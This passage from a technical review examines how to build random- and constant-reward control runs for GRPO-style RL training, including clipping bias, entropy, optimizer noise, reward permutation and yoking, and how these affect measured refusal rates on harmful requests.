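The flat RLOO results are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' gains from unclipped GRPO. The two methods' advantages differ only in scale. RLOO subtracts the average of the other rewards, which gives $G/(G-1)$ times the reward minus the group average, while GRPO divides the reward minus the group average by the group's standard deviation. When the rewards are 16 fair coin tosses, that standard deviation is about 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are nearly twice as large. The small number of runs may matter more. If unclipped training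 wanders at random, as Shao and colleagues observed, results from a few seeds can easily look flat, rising or falling. Even the six runs per model that Chen and colleagues averaged for one comparison are not many.

### Whether the clipping bias is too small to matter

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against clipping as the cause. They split the training objective for one rollout into an unclipped term and the correction from the upper clipping limit, and compare the average absolute size of the two. For rollouts of 4,096 tokens, groups of 16 and clipping on 0.1% of tokens, the unclipped term is at least 17.15 times larger than the correction.

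This comparison ignores signs. Under random rewards, the unclipped term is positive as often as it is negative, so it mostly cancels over a run, but the clipping bias may keep the same sign. The following estimate illustrates this difference and comes from neither paper.

Let the typical unclipped push in one update have size 1, and let the bias have size 1/17.15. After $T$ updates, the random pushes have carried the model a typical distance of $\sqrt{T}$, as in any random walk, while the bias has carried it $T/17.15$. The two distances are equal when

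$$\sqrt{T}=\frac{T}{17.15},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=17.15^2\approx 294.$$

After 100 updates the random part is still larger than the bias (10 versus about 6), but after 2,400 updates the bias is larger (140 versus 49). Shao and colleagues' main run would have made 2,400 updates if each of its 300 steps contained eight updates.

Two adjustments change the estimate substantially, in opposite directions. The ratio of 17 is a loose lower bound. Chen and colleagues use a maximum overshoot of 0.449 and a maximum advantage of 3.75. If only one token in a thousand is subject to clipping, the clipping correction averages at most 0.001 × 0.449 × 3.75, or about 0.0017, per token, which puts the ratio above 500. The crossing would then come after roughly 300,000 updates.

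But that ratio is for a single rollout, and each update averages over 128. Most of the random pushes cancel before the weights move, so the crossing comes about 128 times sooner, at roughly 2,400 updates, which is about the length of the run in question.

This estimate assumes that the bias keeps its direction for the whole run, and it compares values of the objective even though the updates depend on its gradients. It is far too rough to decide who is right, but it does show that a large ratio for one rollout doesn't rule out a clipping effect over thousands of updates. A low clip fraction is therefore no reason to skip the control run.

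### Entropy

The research groups agree more about entropy than about accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards lowered entropy steadily when clipping was on and raised it when clipping was off. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decline by treating the two clipping limits separately. They analyze a simplified model that has its own adjustable score for every token in every context. For random rewards, one of their results is that a small update changes the entropy at a given position by approximately

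$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx c\,\big[P_{\text{low}}(S_{\text{low}}-\mathcal{H})-P_{\text{high}}(S_{\text{high}}-\mathcal{H})\big].$$

$P_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that the next token's ratio is below the lower limit. $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprise of such tokens, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. $P_{\text{high}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit, and $c$ is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is the average surprise over all tokens.

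Tokens that leave the range tend to be rarer than average, so both differences in the formula are positive. The lower limit therefore raises entropy by stopping the optimizer from making rare tokens even less likely, while the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping it from making them more likely.

This result depends on how concentrated a language model's predictions are. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Park and colleagues found that a single token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training, and at 86% after 360 steps of RL. When they started from a freshly initialized network, whose predictions are nearly uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

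When both clipping limits are set to the usual 0.2, the upper limit has the larger effect and entropy falls. Park and colleagues saw this under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and also when the loss included a KL penalty. Entropy fell even in model families whose mathematics scores had barely improved under random rewards.

They also tested the theory on a real network with AdamW, GRPO's usual optimizer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for one update, copied the entire training state, and then made the second update four times: with neither clipping limit, only the lower, only the upper, and both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit reduced it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. These changes are small because they come from a single update. The test used real rewards, but it is the cleanest evidence on how clipping affects entropy because the copies differed only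 in the clipping rule.

The clipping limits can also make a control run behave differently from the run it is meant to match. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones. Real rewards also lower entropy by suppressing wrong answers. A team that raises the upper limit, as *DAPO* does, should therefore not expect its random-reward run to sharpen the model as equal limits would.

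Without clipping, the effect of random rewards on entropy is of second order in the step size, and its sign depends on the starting probabilities. Chen and colleagues work this out for a choice between two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. The expected change in entropy has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

This quantity is positive when $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy falls on average in that range and rises on average outside it. This happens because entropy, plotted against the log-odds $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$, forms a bell that peaks at even odds. Near the peak the curve bends downward, so a random step lowers entropy on average. In the tails it bends upward, so a step toward the middle raises entropy more than an equal step outward lowers it.

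If a model can only refuse or comply, a request that it refuses 95% of the time is on the tail of the bell curve, and unclipped random updates would tend to move the refusal rate closer to 50%. A request that it refuses 70% of the time is near the top of the curve, where the same updates would tend to move the rate toward either 0% or 100%.

Park and colleagues regard lower entropy as the main effect of training on random rewards. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping lowers entropy but deny that this reliably improves a model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME exams, its accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data and improved little. The stronger QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early passes. Their explanation is that, as entropy falls, a model puts more probability on the outputs that were already most likely, whether right or wrong.

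### Noise from the optimizer

Even with no clipping and no average push, a run still takes a random walk, and the optimizer affects how long its steps are. Plain gradient descent takes small steps when gradients are small. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, rescales them. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, it changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta_t=\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},$$

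where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and $v_t$ is a running average of their squares.

Suppose the gradient for one weight is pure noise of typical size $g$. Then $\sqrt{v_t}$ is about $g$. The running average $m_t$ is zero in expectation, but it covers only the last ten or so gradients, so they don't cancel completely. With the customary setting, in which each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average, the typical size of $m_t$ is

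$$g\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}}\approx 0.23\,g.$$

The typical step is therefore $0.23\,\eta$ whatever the value of $g$, so gradients a hundred times weaker would produce steps of the same size. A perfectly consistent gradient produces steps of size $\eta$, only about four times as long.

The difference between the effects of noise and a consistent gradient grows over a run, because noisy steps partly cancel each other. After $T$ updates, noise has moved a weight by about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ and a consistent gradient has moved it by about $\eta T$. With Shao and colleagues' learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and 2,400 updates, these distances are about 0.000025 and 0.0012. Noise moves each weight only about one-fiftieth as far, but it moves a great many weights at once.

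Adam's rescaling may also explain why a random reward given with a probability of only 0.001 still led to a large gain in the mathematics experiments. In most updates of such a run, every advantage is zero. The running average of squared gradients therefore shrinks, and the rare nonzero gradient produces a much larger step. Lowering the learning rate would make the steps smaller, but multiplying all rewards by 0.1 would not, because GRPO's division by $s$ and Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ both cancel the change.

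None of this predicts how much refusal will change, because that depends on how sensitive refusal is to small random changes in the weights. Guo and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples can undo refusal, which suggests considerable sensitivity. But supervised examples push the weights in a consistent direction, so random changes of the same total length would probably do less damage.

### What sharpening and noise would do to refusal

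Nobody has measured which of these effects dominates on harmful requests, but they lead to different predictions. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. In these examples, the model either refuses a request or complies with it.

Sharpening makes a model's most likely response to a request even more likely. A simple version squares the odds. If the model has a 70% chance of refusing a request, the odds of refusal are 7 to 3. Squaring them gives 49 to 9, or an 84% chance. A 30% chance of refusal falls to 16%. The most likely response to each request doesn't change.

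Noise shifts the log-odds of refusing each request by a random amount, up or down with equal probability. This lowers the average refusal rate for requests the model usually refuses, because a rate of 95% can fall much further than it can rise. With normally distributed noise, the average drops from 95% to about 93% if the standard deviation is 1 and about 86% if it is 2.

| Chance of refusal before training | After squaring the odds | Average after noise (standard deviation 1) | Average after noise (standard deviation 2) |
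|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% | 93% | 86% |
| 70% | 84% | 67% | 63% |
| 30% | 16% | 33% | 37% |
| 20% | 6% | 24% | 30% |

If the last row describes harmless requests, sharpening would cut over-refusal from 20% to 6% and make refusal of clearly harmful requests almost certain. The model would look better on both measures, although the rewards contained no information about safety. Noise would make both measures worse. A learned tendency to comply would lower both refusal and over-refusal. For example, subtracting 1 from every log-odds lowers refusal from 95% to 87% and over-refusal from 20% to 8%. A drop in refusal with a rise in over-refusal suggests noise, while a drop in both suggests a general shift toward compliance, though one noisy run could produce such a shift by chance.

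An average over a mixed set of requests can hide sharpening almost completely. Suppose a model refuses 80 requests 95% of the time and another 20 requests 30% of the time, for an average of 82%. Squaring the odds of refusal for each request raises the average to 83%, while refusal of the 20 weaker requests falls by about half. To detect this, a study needs to take several samples per request and report refusal separately for requests that began above and below 50%.

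Measuring refusal at several temperatures would also help. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, and for a two-way choice, halving the temperature squares the odds. If training only sharpened the model, its refusal rates at temperature 1 should resemble those of the untrained model at 0.5, and its rates at zero should not have changed. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would flip about 7% of the requests that began with a 95% refusal rate, so their refusal rate at temperature zero would fall from 100% to about 93%. With a standard deviation of 1, hardly any would flip, and a test at temperature zero would not detect the damage. Real refusals take many tokens, so these matches can only be approximate.

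Studies need to measure entropy on harmful prompts, because training logs usually cover only the training prompts, and falling entropy on coding problems doesn't show that the model has become more decided about harmful requests. The first few tokens of the response are the most useful to measure, since the model often commits to refusing or complying there. If the model refuses a request 95% of the time, the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying is 0.20 in natural-log units. Squaring the odds of refusal reduces it to 0.02, while adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds raises the average to about 0.23.

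The clip fraction is the share of tokens for which clipping removes the gradient. If it is zero throughout training, as it must be with one gradient step per batch, any sharpening has another cause. If it is above zero, clipping may have contributed. The upper and lower limits then need separate counts, because they push entropy in opposite directions and a combined count doesn't reveal which limit affected more tokens.

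The effect of noise may also vary between runs. If noise affects each request separately, the rate will rise for some requests and fall for others, but every run will have roughly the same lower average. If one random shift applies to all requests in a run, the averages will differ between runs. With a standard deviation of 1 and a starting rate of 95%, a run shifted down by one standard deviation would end at 87%, and a run shifted up by one would end at 98%.

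## Building a random-reward run that matches the real one

In their main random-reward run, Shao and colleagues rewarded each response with a probability of 50%. A real coding reward is rarely given half the time. When the rates differ, replacing the real reward with this random one removes the information in the reward but also changes how much training the model gets.

Suppose a model solves every problem with probability $p$ and trains in groups of $G$ rollouts. The share of mixed groups, meaning those with at least one pass and one failure, is

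$$f(p)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With groups of eight and a 90% success rate, 57% of groups contain both successes and failures and so produce a gradient. If a fair coin assigns the rewards, 99% do. The control therefore trains on about 1.7 times as many groups as the real run. If refusal falls in both runs, some of the control's drop may come from this extra training, in which case the team will attribute too little of the real run's drop to the content of its reward.

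The advantages also differ in size. At a 90% success rate, two thirds of the mixed groups contain a single failure, which gets an advantage of −2.65 while each pass gets +0.38. Under a fair coin, only 6% of groups are split that unevenly, and most advantages are close to +1 or −1.

The imbalance grows as the reward rate approaches 0 or 1. By Mroueh's formula, if one response in 16 earns a reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. The rewarded response accounts for 15/16 of the group's total squared advantage. If the reward is random and that response happens to be a rare refusal, the update pushes strongly toward refusing. If 15 of the 16 earn a reward, the one unrewarded response gets −3.87. When a fair coin assigns the rewards, only about one group in 2,000 has either of these splits.

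Adam's rescaling cancels only part of the mismatch. Mao and colleagues show that the mean squared advantage under a fair coin is $1-2^{1-G}$, which is the share of mixed groups, because the mean squared advantage within any mixed group is 1. In the 90% example, the fair coin therefore makes the noise in the gradient about 1.3 times as large. The clipping bias depends on the mean absolute advantage, which rises from 0.42 to 0.93, a factor of 2.2. If the two runs clip equally often, the ratio of bias to noise is then about 1.7 times as large. Adam's rescaling can't change this ratio because it divides the bias and the noise by the same number.

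The mismatch can be much larger in practice. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that up to 80% of prompts produced zero-variance groups when they trained models to call tools (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026). At 80%, fair-coin rewards would have produced about five times as many mixed groups. The share of zero-variance groups also changed during training, so a control that matches at the first step may not match later.

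### Four ways to assign the rewards

The simplest repair is to keep the independent coin tosses but set their rate to the real run's average success rate.

```
for each rollout i:
    reward[i] = 1 with probability p, else 0
```

A coin set to the real run's average success rate preserves the overall frequency of rewards but ignores differences between prompts. Suppose the model always solves 80% of the problems and solves the other 20% half the time. Its average success rate is 90%, but only 20% of its groups are mixed, compared with 57% under a coin set to 90%. Using the average rate never gives fewer mixed groups than the varied rates behind it, because $f$ is concave.

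Tossing the coins at each prompt's own success rate fixes this.

```
for each prompt q:
    p = success rate on q, from a separate estimate
    for each rollout i of q:
        reward[i] = 1 with probability p, else 0
```

Drawing random rewards at each prompt's estimated success rate preserves that rate and, on average, the prompt's share of mixed groups. The estimate must come from separate samples. If the program uses the pass rate of the group it is about to reward, a group with seven passes out of eight has a 34% chance of becoming all passes, while a uniform group stays uniform. In the original 90% example, this would reduce the share of mixed groups from 57% to 42%.

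Permutation needs no estimate. The program grades the control's own rollouts with the real checker and then shuffles the rewards within each group.

```
for each prompt q:
    r = rewards from the real checker for q's rollouts
    reward = random shuffle of r
```

Permuting rewards within each group preserves the success rate, the zero-variance groups and the exact set of advantages, but assigns those advantages to rollouts at random. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group pass, each rollout has the same chance $k/G$ of receiving a reward, so its expected advantage is zero regardless of its content.

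The program has to accept shuffles that leave the rewards unchanged, which happen an eighth of the time in a group with one failure out of eight. If it redrew them until the rewards changed, the failing rollout would always receive a reward. If that rollout was a refusal, the control would then train the model to refuse.

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shuffled outcome labels across complete responses without changing how often each outcome occurred. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 1.7 points lower than with the real labels, although each variant had only one training run. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) instead moved rewards between prompts, to test whether other models' rewards carried information about a particular prompt. A refusal control needs to shuffle rewards within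 each group, because shuffling individual rewards across prompts would bring the share of mixed groups in the varied example back up from 20% to about 57%.

Yoking gives the control, or twin, the rewards that the real run earned. Both runs use the same prompts in the same order.

```
for each step t and prompt q:
    for each rollout i of q:
        reward[i] = real_run_log[t][q][i]
```

Replaying the real run's logged rewards in the control run preserves their values and timing exactly. However, the control needs a different random seed for sampling. If it starts from the same weights with the same sampling seed, its first rollouts are identical to the real run's, so the logged rewards are correct for them. The two models then make the same update and generate the same next batch, and the control becomes a copy of the real run.

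Under Mao and colleagues' strict test, a reward is truly random only if replacing the checker with any other checker leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. In code, two runs with the same random draws but different checkers should end with identical weights. Rewards assigned by coin toss at a rate chosen in advance pass this test. Permutation fails because the checker determines which groups contain both passes and failures, and yoking fails because a different checker would have produced a different log. Permutation and yoking both hide which rollout passed but still reveal something about how hard each prompt is.

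Which prompts get the most updates may matter in a random-reward run. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small Qwen model and 0.8 on another by training mainly on prompts with predicted success rates near one half. Choosing randomly from the same candidate prompts didn't reproduce the gain. Those runs used real rewards, so the effect may not carry over to a random-reward run. Concentrating the random run's updates on these prompts is probably acceptable in a refusal study, because the real run does the same.

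### When the two models diverge

At the first step, permutation and yoking produce groups with the same distribution of rewards. The distributions differ once the real run improves at the task and the control doesn't. In the varied example, suppose the real run learns to solve the harder problems 90% of the time, while the control still solves them half the time.

| Rewards | Mixed groups at the start | Mixed groups later |
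|---|---|---|
| Real run | 20% | 11% |
| Fair coin | 99% | 99% |
| Coin at the starting average of 90% | 57% | 57% |
| Coin at each prompt's starting rate | 20% | 20% |
| Permuted within each group | 20% | 20% |
| Yoked to the real run | 20% | 11% |

Permuted rewards depend on the control's own success rate, and by the later stage the permuted control has nearly twice as many mixed groups as the real run. Yoking keeps the real run's reward schedule, but the rewards no longer match the yoked control's performance, so a problem that this control always fails can still produce a mixed group.

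Yoking seems better for explaining a refusal loss that a team has already measured, because it reproduces the amount and timing of the real run's updates. Permutation is easier to run without a complete log, and it is safer if the control collapses. If the model fails every problem, permutation produces only zero-variance groups, so the reward no longer updates its weights, whereas a yoked control would keep receiving random updates.

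### The yoked experiment on language models

Yoking comes from animal research. In a classic experiment, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them. The psychologist Russell Church objected that the shocks fit the behavior of the animal that ended them better than its partner's, and that testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) avoided individual differences by using identical copies of a language model.

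Schulz trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a text game in which the model chooses A or B twice. In each pair, the contingent copy received a reward with probability 0.9 after answering B and then A, and with probability 0.1 after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its answers. Schulz updated each copy 64 times, using eight plays per update, then kept only the weights and measured how quickly each copy learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens.

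On the new task, the contingent copies' expected reward minus costs improved by 4.02 points more than their twins' (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs. It was 3.02 points across eight other starting checkpoints and 3.90 points with the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

The difference could have meant that the contingent copies learned something useful or that random rewards damaged the yoked copies. To distinguish these, Schulz trained reference copies with no reward updates, only the supervised practice on a second game that every copy received. Compared with the reference copies, the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval that included zero, and the contingent copies gained 3.81 points more. Random rewards therefore did little harm to later learning here.

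Yoking matched the rewards but not the answers the copies gave. In 4,096 plays, the contingent copies gave the rewarded sequence 4,039 times and their yoked twins gave it 634 times, so the contingent copies' advantage might have come from practicing different answers. To test this, Schulz trained more copies on the contingent copies' answers without the rewards for individual plays. These gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, which was most of the full benefit.

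A second experiment removed the difference in practice between the copies by training both copies in each of 16 pairs on the same prewritten answers in the same order. Each copy received two rewards in every set of eight plays. In one copy the rewards always followed the sequence B, A, while in the other they went to plays chosen without regard to the answers. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 points (interval 7.71 to 9.45).

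Schulz trained only part of the weights of small models playing button games and didn't measure refusal. The result still affects how to read a yoked control in a safety study. If the model from the real run refuses less than the yoked model, the cause may be the rewards or the different responses that each model wrote and trained on. Both belong to the reward-content effect, since the rewards produced the different responses. To separate them, a team could train two copies of a model on the same saved rollouts, one with real rewards and one with shuffled rewards. This is no longer ordinary GRPO, so it would supplement the yoked run rather than replace it.

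### Leaks that make a random reward informative

Schulz's first experiment also shows that a small penalty can shape behavior. Each copy lost 0.2 in reward whenever it answered B first, and this penalty depended on the copy's own answer even for the yoked twins. The twins learned to avoid it, answering A twice in 2,369 of the 4,096 plays, compared with 23 for the contingent copies. Schulz included the penalty deliberately, but in a refusal study a similar term can remain by accident when a programmer replaces the test result with a coin toss and leaves the rest of the reward code in place.

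A length penalty can leak in this way. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group win the coin toss, but two are too long and lose 0.01. Without the penalty, the group would have no gradient. With it, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives the two long responses advantages of −1.73 and the others +0.58, the same values as if two programs had failed their tests. Refusals tend to be short, so this leak may favor them. It affects 43% of groups with a 90% coin but under 1% with a fair coin, so the control that better matches the real run is more exposed.

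*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, analyzes the same amplification. Its rewards averaged the choices of several people, and one person's vote out of 40 could receive the same advantage as a unanimous vote. In one run without length control, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with length control, so the run without it is a worst case.

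A format gate is more damaging. Suppose the program tosses a fair coin only for responses with the required answer tags and gives everything else zero. If one of eight rollouts is a plain refusal without tags, the refusal's average advantage is −0.93 instead of zero, so the random reward trains the model not to refuse. A timeout that sets the reward to zero similarly penalizes slow tool use and favors any response that ends quickly.

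Some training code subtracts a KL penalty from each reward instead of adding it to the loss. The reward then depends on the probability the reference model assigns to the response, so training pushes the control toward the reference model's behavior, which may include refusing. A KL term in the loss doesn't make the reward informative, but it has to be the same in the control and the real run. Mao and colleagues used a coefficient of zero with correct-answer rewards and 0.01 with random ones, so the two conditions differed in more than the reward. Their term also didn't have the gradient of a true KL penalty, so it is unclear how strongly it kept the model near its starting point.

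Filters are harder to spot because they can act after the reward. For example, a program may give an agent's failed trajectories zero reward and count them in the group average, but drop them before the update. The remaining trajectories then have a positive average advantage, so training favors whatever keeps a trajectory from failing. If the program instead drops failures before assigning random rewards and computes the average over the remaining trajectories, the expected update is zero, though only those trajectories contribute noise.

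Prompt filters can also create a mismatch between the control and the real run. Liu and colleagues saved computation by skipping prompts that the model had solved in every rollout during recent passes through the data. If a fair coin assigns the rewards, all eight rollouts in a group are marked correct only once in 256 times, so the control would skip almost no prompts. Another kind of filter replaces groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. With this filter, filling a batch of 64 mixed groups takes about 112 prompts at a 90% success rate and 65 with a fair coin. Giving the control the real run's list of prompts avoids both differences.

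The safest way to build a permuted control is to shuffle the final reward used in the advantage calculation, after all bonuses and penalties have been applied. Selecting the best of several control runs by task score reintroduces information from the checker. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of eight runs adds at most three bits of information, but even one bit can be enough to distinguish an excellent run from a poor one.

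### Agents that take many steps

An agent's trajectory may contain dozens of model responses, so the random reward can be drawn once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. The control should use whichever matches the real reward. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) trained web agents with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end and applied it to every step, so a matched control for that setup needs one draw per trajectory.

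Drawing a separate random reward for each step would distribute the updates differently from drawing one per trajectory. At a 90% success rate and with groups of eight, one draw per trajectory leaves 43% of groups with no gradient at any step. With a separate draw at each of 20 steps, almost every group would have a gradient at some step. Separate draws could also reward a refusal at step three while penalizing the search just before it, whereas a single draw strengthens or weakens the whole episode, as the real reward does.

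Other agents receive rewards during the task. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) compared trajectory-level training, in which every turn shares one advantage, with turn-level rewards grouped by action. A control for turn-level rewards needs to shuffle them within the same groups that the real run uses to compute advantages. If the real reward combines step scores with a final result, the control needs to shuffle the step scores at the step level and the final results at the trajectory level.

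To test a step-level shuffle, Singh and colleagues estimated how much each part of a mathematics solution contributed to success, then shuffled those scores within the solution. They compared the part of the update that varied credit within a solution with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the real scores and −0.01 for the shuffled ones, so the shuffle had removed the useful direction from that part of the update. It preserved each solution's total score, though, so a team that wants an uninformative reward also has to shuffle the totals between trajectories.

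### What to log and match

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) offers a useful model from supervised training. Its control arms kept the prompts, data order, optimizer and number of updates and changed only the labels. One of them also matched how often the labels departed from the original model's choice at each level of difficulty. For a random-reward run, the corresponding list is:

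- The prompts in order, including any that a filter skipped or discarded, together with the system prompt and chat template.
- The number of rewarded rollouts in each group and the share of mixed groups at each step, since averages over the whole run can hide a mismatch that develops late.
- The mean absolute and mean squared advantage after all filters, with separate figures for rollouts that refuse.
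- The number of optimizer steps and generated tokens. These can't always both match: Singh and colleagues found that one reward led standard GRPO by 1.5 points after equal updates but trailed by 14.3 after equal tokens. A refusal control should match updates first.
- The learning rate, the optimizer settings, and the size of the gradient before and after any limit on its norm.
- The share of tokens outside each clipping limit, even with one step per batch. Mao and colleagues recorded such tokens in about 0.24% of steps in their newer experiments, which mostly took one step per group, possibly because their code computed the old and new probabilities in different modes.
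- The KL coefficient and whether the term enters the reward or the loss.
- The correlation within groups between the reward and response length, required format, correctness and refusal. In the control, all four should be close to zero.
- Response length, entropy and drift on a fixed set of prompts, which the control doesn't have to match but which a later comparison at equal drift will need.
- The random seeds for sampling, rewards and data order, recorded separately so that a yoked twin can share the data order without sharing the sampling seed.

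## Constant-reward runs and what they can detect

A random reward keeps the updates and removes the information from them. Under GRPO, a constant reward removes the updates as well. Suppose every rollout in a group earns the same reward $c$, and the code adds a small constant $\delta$ to the denominator of the advantage. The proof, which *BV-Blend* (2026) sets out for the advantages, takes three lines:

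$$r_1=\dots=r_G=c\quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r=c,\quad s=0$$

$$A_i=\frac{c-c}{0+\delta}=0$$

$$u_{i,t}=\min(\rho_{i,t}\cdot 0,\ \hat\rho_{i,t}\cdot 0)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta u_{i,t}=0$$

The last line holds for any weights $\theta$, so neither clipping nor repeated steps on the same rollouts can create a gradient. Without $\delta$, the second line would be 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case, as standard GRPO code does.

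Shao and colleagues confirmed the result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by setting the probability of their random reward to zero. The loss was constant and every gradient was zero, so the model's weights did not change. The experiment tested mathematics rather than refusal, but without a change in weights, the model's refusal behaviour would also stay the same.

### What can still move the weights

Shao and colleagues used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Other recipes include terms that don't depend on the reward.

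A KL penalty acts only when the model differs from its reference. With the estimate $x-\log x-1$, the gradient with respect to a token's log-probability is proportional to $1-x$, which is zero when the two models agree. If the reference is the starting model, the penalty has no effect until something else moves the weights. If the reference is another model, such as an earlier checkpoint, a constant-reward run gradually turns the model into the reference, and refusal may change considerably.

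Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward can also make the reward vary between rollouts. The program that samples responses and the program that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities, so the penalty may differ between rollouts by 0.0001 even at the start of training. GRPO then amplifies these differences, just as it amplifies those caused by a small length penalty.

An entropy bonus has a gradient from the first step and makes responses more varied. Weight decay also acts at every step, but it is usually negligible. With Shao and colleagues' learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a typical decay setting of 0.01, each weight shrinks by about 0.001% over 2,400 updates. If a run loads optimizer state from an earlier training stage, the weights will move for a few dozen steps because Adam's running average still contains old gradients.

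Rounding can matter more than weight decay. If a program adds eight rewards of 0.1 in sequence using 32-bit arithmetic, the computed mean is too high by about $7\times10^{-9}$. With $\delta$ at $10^{-6}$, every rollout gets an advantage of −0.007, and with no $\delta$ every rollout gets −1. Training then lowers the probability of everything the model writes, and Adam may amplify this effect even when the advantage is only −0.007. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training agents, sets the advantage to zero when all rewards in a group are equal, to avoid amplifying numerical noise. A constant reward of exactly 0 or 1 also avoids the rounding error.

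### A check on the pipeline

A constant reward under GRPO leaves the model unchanged, so a constant-reward run can't test whether a long series of updates damages refusal. It can detect changes in the measured refusal rate caused by the rest of the pipeline. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before the run and 90% afterwards, and a comparison shows identical weights, the rest of the pipeline caused the five-point drop.

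The prompt template is one likely cause of a change in refusal rate. Liu and colleagues found that a tool-using model scored 6 to 8 percentage points higher on multi-turn tasks when it received the same conversation history as separate messages rather than packed into one user turn. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt improved Qwen3-4B at least as much as RL typically does. The study didn't measure refusal, but a training program that saves a chat model with a different template or without its system prompt could plausibly change its refusal rate by as much.

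Checkpoint conversion is another possible cause, because training code often stores weights in a different format or precision from the software that runs the tests. The judge that labels refusals may also have changed between the two measurements, for example because its provider updated the model. To separate these causes, a team can have the judge relabel the saved responses from the first test. If the labels change, the judge is the cause; otherwise, the responses themselves must differ between the two tests.

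Some of the difference may be sampling noise. Liu and colleagues found that multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3% between random seeds, while single-turn scores were fairly stable. It is therefore worth repeating the refusal test with several sampling seeds, but not the constant-reward training, because every training seed ends with the same weights. A few training steps are enough if the model is saved and converted the same way as in the real run.

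The check misses faults that appear only when the weights change. If the program trains correctly but saves the original model by mistake, the constant-reward run still passes. The check also can't show that the judge is accurate. A judge that mistakes every refusal written as a code comment for compliance may cause no errors while the model refuses in plain sentences. If the task reward teaches the model to write everything as code, the measured refusal rate will fall sharply even though the model still refuses.

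### The same reward under other algorithms

The plain policy gradient, the simplest RL method, multiplies each response's gradient by its reward and subtracts no average. Take a coding prompt that the model refuses 25% of the time, and suppose a group of eight contains three refusals and five programs, all with a reward of 1. Raising the log-probability of a refusal pushes the log-odds of refusing up by 0.75 per unit of step size, and raising that of a program pushes them down by 0.25. The average push is

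$$\frac{3\times0.75-5\times0.25}{8}=+0.125.$$

When every response receives a reward of 1, a policy-gradient update that doesn't subtract the mean reward can still change how often a model refuses. If a group of eight responses contains three refusals when two were expected, the update pushes the model toward refusal by 0.125, the difference between the observed and expected refusal rates. A group with one refusal gives −0.125, and a group with two gives zero. These pushes average zero over many groups, but the refusal rate in any single run follows a random walk. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 1 before computing the update, so all eight advantages are zero and the three refusals have no effect.

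Under the plain policy gradient, a constant reward of 1 therefore tests the update process, much as a random reward does under GRPO. A constant reward of 0 produces no update.

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward, and subtracts its prediction from the actual reward. GRPO has no critic and subtracts the group's average reward instead (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *ExTra*). If PPO's critic initially predicts 0.4 and every response earns 1, every response has an advantage of about +0.6, and the update reinforces whatever the model wrote. The advantages shrink as the critic learns to predict 1. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, which magnifies the critic's remaining errors and can keep the updates going indefinitely.

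A constant reward can also favor some responses over others if the critic predicts different rewards for them. Developers sometimes start the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score responses. If that critic predicts 0.2 for refusals and 0.6 for programs, a constant reward of 1 gives refusals an advantage of +0.8 and programs +0.4. Training then favors refusals until the critic has corrected its predictions.

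A run that uses dynamic sampling, *DAPO*'s method of replacing zero-variance groups, never fills a batch under a constant reward. It either keeps sampling without taking a step or stops at a limit on the number of attempts. A team has to turn dynamic sampling off to get a constant-reward checkpoint.

| Algorithm | Every reward is 0 | Every reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | No update | Random updates that average zero |
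| GRPO or RLOO | No update | No update |
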